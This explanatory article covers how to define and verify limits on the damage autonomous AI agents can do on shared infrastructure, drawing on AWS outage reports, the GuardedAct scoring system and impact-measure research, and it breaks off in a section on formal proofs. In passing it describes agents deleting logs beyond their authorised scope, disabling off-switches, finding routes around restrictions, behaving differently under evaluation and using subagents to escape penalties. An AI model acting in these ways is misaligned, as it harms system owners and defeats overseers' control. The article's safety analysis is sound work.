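# Verifying blast-radius limits for autonomous agents acting on shared infrastructure

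## What a blast-radius limit is and what would verify one

A blast-radius limit is a stated bound on the damage an autonomous AI agent can do, and whatever enforces it. Organisations set these limits because agents now work on computer systems that many people depend on, where one bad command can cause harm far beyond the agent's task. Verifying a limit means finding out whether the damage stays within it.

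### Agents and the systems they work on

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and calling other software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report to the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and starts again. The model only produces output such as text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

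A blast-radius limit has to cover whatever an agent might do, because nobody writes out the agent's steps beforehand. A script that restarts a server every midnight does the same thing each time, and an engineer can read it before it runs. An agent asked to make a website faster might restart a server, change a setting or delete old files, depending on what it finds.

Shared infrastructure means computer systems that several users, teams or organisations depend on at once, such as a company's account with a cloud provider, a network, or a store from which programmers download ready-made software. Agents repair faults, install updates and change configurations on these systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a May 2026 post, *How we contain Claude across products*, that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would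 have refused to do a year earlier.

A permission is a rule that lets an account do a specific thing, such as read a database without changing it. A credential is the password, key or token a program uses to prove which account it acts for, and anyone who gets hold of it also gets that account's permissions. Outbound network access is a program's ability to send data from its machine to others. Administrators often restrict it to a list of approved destinations.

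A container isolates a program from the other programs on a machine, though containers usually share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel and files. Both can serve as a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's effects. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product inside containers on Anthropic's servers. Cowork, its desktop product, uses a virtual machine on the user's computer. That virtual machine can access a folder the user chooses, but the user's credentials stay outside it.

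### Reach and blast radius

Suppose an agent has permission to restart 20 servers. No other machine depends on the first 19, but the twentieth runs the login service for 200 more servers, and nobody can log in to those while it is down. The agent's reach is 20, the number of servers it can act on directly. Its blast radius is 220, because restarting all 20 would also make the other 200 unusable. An administrator who checked the agent's permissions would see only the 20 servers it can restart.

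Restarting an ordinary server affects one machine, while restarting the login server affects 201, because the other 200 depend on it. Engineers call the harm to those 200 servers a downstream effect, since it comes through a dependency and the agent never touched them. An agent's blast radius, unlike a single action's, is the worst the agent could do with everything in its reach.

Reach can be wider than the permissions suggest, because it includes every other open path, such as a password someone left in a file. Anthropic came to regard each approved network destination as a grant of everything the agent could do there. Reach can also be wider than scope, meaning the systems and actions the organisation has authorised for the task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical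 case. An organisation deploys an agent to install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

The gap between reach and blast radius is older than AI agents. *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an example from 28 February 2017. An authorised engineer following an established playbook tried to remove a few servers from a subsystem that the billing process used, but mistyped one input and removed more than intended. The extra servers supported two other subsystems, one of which kept the location of every stored object in the region. Both needed a full restart. The storage service took more than four hours to return to normal, and other AWS services that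 relied on it failed in the meantime. AWS then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. That refusal is a small blast-radius limit, with a numerical threshold that the tool enforces.

"Blast radius" originally meant the distance from an explosion within which things suffer its effects. Cloud engineers borrowed the term for outages. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) explains that AWS at first measured reliability as the percentage of time a system was available, and later also worked to reduce the number of customers and resources each outage affects, which the paper calls blast radius reduction. For the database it describes, the paper traces this aim to April 2011, when a faulty network change cut off 13% of the storage volumes in one zone and the resulting flood of recovery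 requests overloaded a control system for the whole region. *Availability in AWS' Physalia* (The Paper Trail, 2020), an engineer's note on that paper, compares repair time to the length of an outage and blast radius to its width.

AWS's main remedy was to divide services into small independent units called cells, which AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares to a ship's watertight compartments. The term "blast radius" also spread beyond Amazon. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a manifesto for engineers who deliberately cause failures in live systems to learn from them, includes the rule "Minimize Blast Radius".

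Anthropic's post applies the same thinking to agents, dividing the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Safeguards and better training have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with the agents' abilities and access, so reducing the likelihood may not be enough. In an invented example, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks and takes down 20 servers each time takes down an average of 0.02 servers per task. A successor that fails once in 10,000 tasks but takes down 220 servers each time averages 0.022. A cap on damage limits the worst case even when nobody knows the failure rate.

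Anthropic describes two ways to impose a blast-radius limit. The first is supervision, in which people or software approve or block each action. But people approve most of what an agent asks for, and "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". The second is containment, which restricts what the agent is able to do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) points out that a tighter sandbox also makes the agent less capable, so the designer has to look for the tightest one in which the agent can still finish its task.

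### Three questions to ask of a limit

Verifying a blast-radius limit means checking that its wording would let an observer recognise a breach, that something enforces it, and that it holds when a capable agent acts.

The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use isolation and segmentation to "limit blast radius of agent failure scenarios". This advice is sensible, but it gives no quantity, so nobody could say when an agent had exceeded the limit. Other authors supply quantities. For example, *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) defines the limit as a set of permitted resources within a damage budget.

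A number alone may still not amount to a bound. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct, a system that simulates an AI model's proposed repairs before any of them reaches the live service. For each repair $a$ it computes

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

where $s$ runs over the services within three steps of the repaired one on a map of dependencies, $w(s)$ is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of a simulated minute that the service spends in a degraded state. Give each of the 200 servers in the login example a weight of 0.5, let each suffer for a tenth of the minute, and together they add 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 to the score. A service counts as degraded once its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. So a service that fails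 outright scores no higher than one whose errors rise by six points for the same time.

GuardedAct then applies a second formula, $RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}(1 - r(a))$, where $r(a)$ expresses how easily an operator can undo that type of action (0.10 for a restart) and $B_{\max}$ is the highest score among the repairs under consideration for the incident. By default, it carries out any repair for which $RC$ is at least 0.6 and sends the others to a person. For example, a restart that scores 40% as high as the highest-scoring candidate has an $RC$ of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so it goes ahead whether that candidate scored 10 or 1,000. The gate may well be useful, but it only compares the available options with one another and sets no ceiling on damage, so an observer has no limit to check it against.

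Anthropic notes that instructions and training shape only what a model tends to do, whereas a sandbox or a missing credential restricts what it can do. These stronger controls limit reach, meaning what the agent can act on directly, but not how far the effects spread. A permission system records which account may restart which server, but not that 200 servers need the login service. Reach and blast radius are easily confused. Anthropic's comparison of its own products lists a container, a local workspace and a shared folder under "blast radius", though all three describe reach. If other systems automatically load a file from the shared folder, the damage can spread beyond it.

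The login example shows how a limit can fail even when it is clearly worded and correctly enforced. Suppose no more than 20 servers may go down, and the permission system restricts the agent to 20 servers. If one of them is the login server, a single restart still takes down ten times as many servers as the limit allows.

A record with no violations is weak evidence that a limit holds, since most agents on most days never try to exceed it. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A limit that held against one model might therefore not hold against a more capable one. The six agencies add that models may behave differently under evaluation, and that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions.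 They conclude that reliable validation of an agent's security is at present "nearly impossible". They also say that checking components one at a time is not enough, because risks often arise from how components interact. Similarly, Huang and Zhou say that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination.

### Dependencies nobody has mapped

In the invented example the reader knows about the login service, but nobody has a full map of the dependencies in real shared infrastructure. Rosenthal (2017), a Netflix engineer, argued in *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a talk with the same title as the manifesto, that such systems had already outgrown the ability of individual people to navigate them. For two hours during the 2017 storage outage, for example, AWS could not update the web page where it reports outages to customers, because the page's administration console depended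 on the failed storage service, which AWS had also built.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes a complete map, which fast-changing systems may not have. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so a service missing from the map can only make the score too low. If the map omits the link between the login server and its 200 dependents, restarting that server looks as harmless as restarting any of the other 19. A pilot study found that effects more than three steps away made up under 2% of the total degradation, but the test bed was a single benchmark application with 30 running components, small enough for someone to map.

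Dependencies are also hard to spot when their effects are delayed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage in which a database service returned errors until 2:40 a.m. and some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to fail at 5:30 a.m. A simulation that covers only the next minute is unlikely to catch failures that begin hours later.

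When the infrastructure spans several organisations, each holds only part of the dependency map. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents interact with those of others, and that failures can then arise which no single organisation's controls can reach. Removing dependencies reduces how much needs to be mapped. Brooker and colleagues kept their cells completely independent for this reason, rejecting designs that would have made parts of the database communicate with one another. This works for a system under one designer, but an agent with credentials for several systems can connect parts that their designers kept separate.

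### What each kind of evidence could show

Even at its best, each kind of published evidence answers only part of the question. Theory can supply a definition of damage precise enough to measure. A formal proof can cover every possible sequence of actions, provided that the real software matches the mathematical description and that the description includes the dependencies that matter. Laboratory tests can find breaches and estimate how often they happen in the test's own setting, but they cannot rule them out. For example, 100 independent runs without a breach are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true breach rate of about 3%. Tests on live systems can uncover undocumented dependencies, but only for the failures that someone is willing to cause. Military doctrine on collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target, can show how an organisation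 estimates harm before it acts. Case reports, including those on the AI evaluations that reached outside systems in 2026, can establish that a particular limit failed, but not how often such limits fail. Observation of deployed agents can come closer to estimating that frequency, at least for damage that somebody noticed and recorded.

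## Theory: measuring an agent's side effects against a baseline

An agent that learns from rewards pursues what its designers reward, which is usually only the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible when a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent walks through the vase because its reward does not depend on it. The paper also gives an example closer to shared infrastructure, in which an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. Designers cannot list every kind of damage in advance, so they cannot add a separate penalty for each.

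An impact measure replaces that list with one formula that scores how much the agent's actions have changed the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. A working formula would give observers a quantity of damage they can check, which many blast-radius limits lack. Most of this work comes from reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents with numerical rewards, and the main experiments date from 2018 to 2020.

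### A task reward minus a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward for one step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, a complete description of the agent's small world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, and $r$ is the task reward. The deviation measure $d$ compares the resulting state, $s_{t+1}$, with a baseline state, $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

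A penalty discourages damage without forbidding it. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the task. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the agent still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it walks around a vase, because the time saved by walking through it is worth less than the penalty. However, a penalty does not set a limit on damage, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of it.

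### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already proposed a version without that weakness. They wanted even a very powerful AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, to leave the world mostly as it was. Their AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores success at the goal, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ is its weight. They put a ceiling on $u$ but none on $R$. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1, $\mu$ is 10, and doing nothing scores zero on both counts. The AI then never chooses a plan with an expected $R$ above 0.1, because the penalty would exceed the most it could gain. So a bounded reward turns the penalty into a cap, though only on the impact that the AI itself predicts.

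"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, the paper suggests sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. It then compares the future if the signal arrives ($X$) with the future if it doesn't ($\neg X$).

Comparing the two futures atom by atom would be useless, since every action moves atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by a very long list of varied measurements, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". The list might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

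$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $w$ is a possible world, $V_w$ is the list of values the measurements take in it, and $P(V_w \mid X)$ is the probability of those values if the AI is on. With a single yes-or-no measurement that has a 50% chance of "yes" without the AI and 53% with it, $R$ is 0.03. With billions of measurements, any exact combination of values is extremely improbable, so this maximum could stay tiny even after a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example and mention softer variants.

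They use probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter then decides a close election. The AI could not have predicted this, so they do not count its choice of food as high impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe how AIs that are each low impact can have a large impact together. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each compute one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI's objective covers only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses and the world hardly changes, so each counts as low impact. With both switched on, the laser hits. Armstrong and Levinstein want this result, but they list as a known problem that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large, unwanted impact.

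### Three baselines

Later researchers turned to gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Doing nothing is easy to define there because the agent has an action, called the no-op, that leaves it where it is. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the current state with the state in which it began. This works as long as the agent is the only source of change. In the paper's Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it when it arrives. The eaten dish counts as a departure from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. The researchers call it interference when the agent stops a change that someone else is making.

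An inaction baseline is the state that would exist now had the agent done nothing since the start. The human would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by stopping the human. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

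*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt. At the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Delayed effects create a new problem. When an agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent receives no penalty. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing for a period after its action, simulates the same period without the action, and compares the two futures.

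All the inaction baselines work poorly when inaction is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the baseline should be a safe way to behave, which is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and several of the same colleagues argued differently in 2020, saying that the baseline represents what happens by default and that a bad default outcome is not the agent's doing. This view suits a blast-radius limit better, because the limit concerns what the agent caused, but it still leaves an agent free to do damage that a failure would have caused anyway.

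### Relative reachability

The deviation measure is a separate choice. The simplest one asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, and it reaches its maximum as soon as there is no way back. An agent that has broken one vase then pays as much as an agent that has broken a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to make the penalty depend on the amount of damage:

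$$d_{RR}(x; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state, $n$ is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every possible state $y$. $R(x; y)$ now stands for the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ (Armstrong and Levinstein used $R$ for the penalty itself). The formula takes each state's reachability from the baseline, subtracts its reachability from the current state, counts any increase as zero, and averages the results. Reachability is

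$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x; y)}\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under that rule, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If it is exactly 1 and chance plays no part, $R$ is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for any other.

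In a world with 10 states, the agent can reach all 10 under the baseline, where the vase is whole. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the 5 in which the vase is broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, each of the 5 lost states adds 1 to the sum and the other 5 add nothing, so the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5. If walking round the vase reduces the agent's reward by 2 points and the penalty applies once, the agent takes the detour when $0.5\beta$ is more than 2, so any weight $\beta$ above 4 protects the vase. If breaking the eggs also makes half the states unreachable and the omelette earns 50 points, the agent still cooks at any weight below 100.

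A discount below 1 also penalizes the agent for reversible changes. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99 and a state three steps away has about 0.97, so the agent receives a small penalty if its action moves a state from one step away to three.

The measure still adds little penalty for further damage once the damage is large. Suppose a world contains many vases, and each combination of whole and broken vases is a state. Breaking the first vase removes half the states, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of the remaining states and adds 0.25. After ten vases the penalty is 0.999, and the next ninety together add less than 0.001. A limit on permanently lost servers based on this score would barely distinguish losing 10 from losing 100.

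### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their agent has its task and also a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things someone might later want from it. In any given state, the penalty for taking action $a$ is

$$\text{penalty}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| q_i(a) - q_i(\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $k$ is the number of auxiliary functions and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. $q_i(a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under function number $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that function as well as possible. The agent's reward becomes

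$$r(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{penalty}(a)}{q_1(\varnothing) + \dots + q_k(\varnothing)}$$

where $r(a)$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight. Turner and colleagues call the sum under the line the scale, and dividing by it keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. For example, suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 after a no-op, and 10, 2 and 6 after some action. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, the scale is 20 and the ratio is 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the paper's default, the agent gives up about 0.2 points of reward for taking the action.

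The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve for nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that action. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hold the agent back from desirable changes.

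The off-switch also shows why rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, with a discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing until the shutdown arrives, the difference is about 250.

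### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged its results over 20 random starts. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In the Sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the vase belt, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the ordinary inaction baseline, while the stepwise baseline worked with every measure.

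A third world tested whether the measures respond to the size of an effect. The agent has to move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline scored 0 with all three baselines, and the other two measures scored close to 1.

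These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score that was hidden from the agent and already included the side effect. Someone deploying an agent whose side effects are unknown would have no such score for choosing the weight.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds, four of them taken or adapted from earlier work. In each, the agent should avoid one thing: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a human. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

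| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, without rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
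| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, penalty on losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The full version passed every test, and most single changes to it brought back a specific failure. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about which measure is better. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough in the crate world. Although they had not told the agent what counted as a side effect, preserving its ability to pursue arbitrary goals protected the things they cared about.

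As Lindner and colleagues note, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method in 2020 to SafeLife, a collection of larger, more complex grid levels that are randomly generated. The levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to the number of living neighbours. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal let it complete its tasks and avoid many side effects. SafeLife is still a simulated board with fixed rules, which makes it very different from a cloud account.

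### An open door and the future-tasks approach

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to undo an effect, even when there is good reason to undo it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to leave a house and go to a shop. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome. Closing the door would save the vase but bring the agent no reward, so the agent leaves it open.

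An inaction baseline that runs from the start solves the problem, because if the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have survived. But the same baseline also leads an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest a distinction that neither baseline makes. An agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but not the consequences the task was meant to achieve, such as the saved vase. Drawing this distinction requires a causal map of the task, and they leave the general case unsolved.

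The 2020 paper also starts from a different account of why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else later in the same world. The agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable,

$$\text{extra reward} = \beta D \cdot \frac{V_1(x) + \dots + V_n(x)}{n}$$

where $x$ is again the current state, $n$ is the number of possible future tasks, and $V_i(x)$ is how well the agent could do on task $i$ from there. The factor $D$ is 1 at the end of the current task and a small constant before then, and $\beta$ is again a weight. Each future task consists of reaching one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target.

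This formula on its own leads to interference, since sushi that a human has eaten is no use for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline from the start. The agent earns credit for a future task only once both could have finished it:

$$V_i(x, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(x),\, N_i(b))}\big]$$

Here $b$ is the baseline state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $N_i$ is the number of steps to the target of task $i$. The sushi is gone in the baseline world, so a task that needs it is worth zero whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to take the sushi. A task that needs the vase is achievable in the baseline world, so the agent loses the credit for that task if it breaks the vase.

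The paper also gives the first formal definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some behaviour earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline does. In a world without chance events, the formula above rules out this incentive, because the agent's credit for a task can never exceed what the baseline state would earn, and following the baseline earns exactly that amount. Shared infrastructure has many chance events, and Krakovna and colleagues left the proof for that case to later work.

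In tests, a learning agent with no extra reward caused two side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, and three in a version with three of each. An agent that computed the future-task reward exactly caused none in the smaller puzzle but ran out of memory on the larger one. An agent that approximated the reward with a neural network averaged 0.53 side effects per episode in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger one.

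### The penalty weight and the agent's predictions

Every version needs a weight, $\mu$, on the penalty for side effects. The natural way to set it is to start so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A designer might lower $\mu$ a million times without effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. They add that no safe setting may exist, because even the news that the AI did something could have effects.

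In Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, which makes every auxiliary goal unachievable and raises the scaled penalty to its maximum of 1. The net reward for finishing is then $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, so the agent never finishes if the weight is above 1. In the crate world, low weights brought the side effects back. Weights in between worked, but the researchers could find them by trial and error because breaking a simulated vase does no harm.

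The score also depends on what the agent can predict. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that a real agent uses its own imperfect model of the world to compute the baseline and the deviation from it. The agent may have an incentive to change the model so that its actions look harmless. The paper also reviews a loophole involving subagents, which are programs the agent creates that then act independently. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself can achieve, so penalizing gains in that ability may miss gains made by a subagent. A measure of the world's condition, like the twenty billion questions, does not depend on who acted.

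### Can a measure avoid value judgements?

The main objection to impact measures is that choosing what to count already involves listing what people care about, which the measures are meant to avoid. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Several reactions yield the same product, some with harmless waste such as oxygen and others with toxic waste. The agent picks the reaction that produces the least waste by mass, even if nearly all of that waste is toxic. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, since a high weight shuts down the plant and a low one allows the toxic waste to be released. The agent would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

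Naiff and Goel repeat an example by Armstrong on a larger scale. An AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which over a billion years shifts the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

One reply is that the measure needs a wide range of goals, but not necessarily the right one. Turner and colleagues' results with random auxiliary functions support this, but in a world with so few objects, almost any goal involves the crate or the vase. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a complex world someone has to choose the value functions, which brings back the problem of specifying what matters.

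Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on human values, but argue that measuring it requires less agreement than fully specifying those values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that its impact is large. Where they disagree about size, a designer can take the highest estimate, $\max(d_A, d_B)$ for two people A and B, because an overestimate makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. The designer can also use rough proxies for what people value, because a change big enough to make the moon disappear would also affect things they care about directly.

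The objection seems right about universal measures. It is weaker against a limit for one organisation's computers, because their owner can state which services matter and how much. The owner's statement is still a value judgement, like weighing civilian harm against military advantage in the legal test of proportionality, but other people can read and dispute it.

### Language-model agents and effects on others

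By 2025 most agents of practical interest ran on language models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they need observable states. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses that gap mathematically. His agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and is penalized for shifting the expected value of the auxiliary goals. Low impact ranks fourth among its five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. But the one-step version assumes that the no-op leaves the world exactly as it is, which is false wherever other people are at work.

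In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight after each observed outcome, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a chosen target. This improves on setting the weight by guesswork. But the target limits how often violations occur rather than how much damage they do, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

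Some work looks at harm to other parties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in an agent meant to act altruistically, but penalises only changes for the worse. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two language-model agents in a shared code repository, where one agent's favour for the other could break an absent team's service. In a run of 200 tasks designed to include this risk, 43.9% of the favours did harm, although a safe alternative always existed. With a penalty for harming the absent team, the share fell to 24.1%.

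The agents also did fewer favours, on 70.5% of tasks instead of 77.5%. Together, the two changes cut harmful favours from about 34 per 100 tasks to about 17. Half the harm remained even though the penalty was much easier to define than a general impact measure. The researchers had written tests for the absent team's service, so they could tell exactly when a favour broke it.

Penalties like this are still unusual for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects during evaluation rather than training.

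### A shared system, where others keep acting

The baseline is the most useful part of this theory for shared infrastructure. A limit on an agent such as "no more than 4 servers may go down" is incomplete, because servers also go down for other reasons. The limit should cover servers that are down and would have been up if the agent had not acted.

Suppose an agent may cause at most 4 server outages. All 220 servers in a system are running when it starts work at noon, and 12 are down at one o'clock. A starting-state baseline compares the system with how it was at noon, so all 12 outages count against the agent. That is safe in benchmarks that compare a system before and after a run, if nobody else acts during the test. In a live system, engineers may have planned to take some servers down for maintenance. If they would have taken down 9 of the 12 anyway, the agent caused 3 outages and stayed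 within its limit. But nobody observed the hour without the agent, so the 9 is a prediction. If the true number could be anything from 6 to 11, the agent caused between 1 and 6 outages, and no one can tell whether it broke the limit.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their gridworld experiments by giving their agents a perfect model of what happens after a no-op. Real operators also react to what the agent does. An engineer who sees a server fail may reroute its traffic and overload another machine. An inaction baseline that runs from the start counts the overload against the agent, since the engineer would not have rerouted the traffic if the agent had done nothing. A stepwise baseline counts it only if the agent's rollout predicted the engineer's reaction.

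Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing how likely each outcome is under the agent's actions with how likely it is under the baseline actions, averaged over everything the agent does not control, instead of comparing single histories. This would stop the agent from being penalized for ordinary fluctuations. They knew of no working implementation in 2021, and the method would still need a good model of what everyone else does.

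The computation for exact relative reachability grows quickly with the number of servers because it compares all pairs of states. Twenty servers that are each either up or down have $2^{20}$ states, about a million, which makes about a trillion pairs. Any practical version has to use a simplified model, which misses any damage that spreads through a link it omits. The dependency map behind GuardedAct's score has the same limitation.

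When several agents share a system, limiting each one's impact may not limit their combined impact enough, a problem Armstrong and Levinstein noticed with their low-impact AIs. If 50 agents may each take down 4 servers, together they can take down 200 without any agent exceeding its limit. Each agent's baseline also includes the other 49, so a prediction of what would have happened without one agent depends on what all the others would have done.

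## Formal proof: what can be proved about an agent's permissions

A program can check a limit on an agent's permissions without a baseline, because the permissions are written down before the agent starts and can be compared with what the agent should be allowed to do.

In most permission systems, an agent that wants to act sends a request that names the account, the action and the resource. A policy is a set of written rules that sorts every possible request into allowed and denied. If $A$ is the set of requests the policy allows and $L$ is the set the limit tolerates, the limit holds when

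$$A \subseteq L$$

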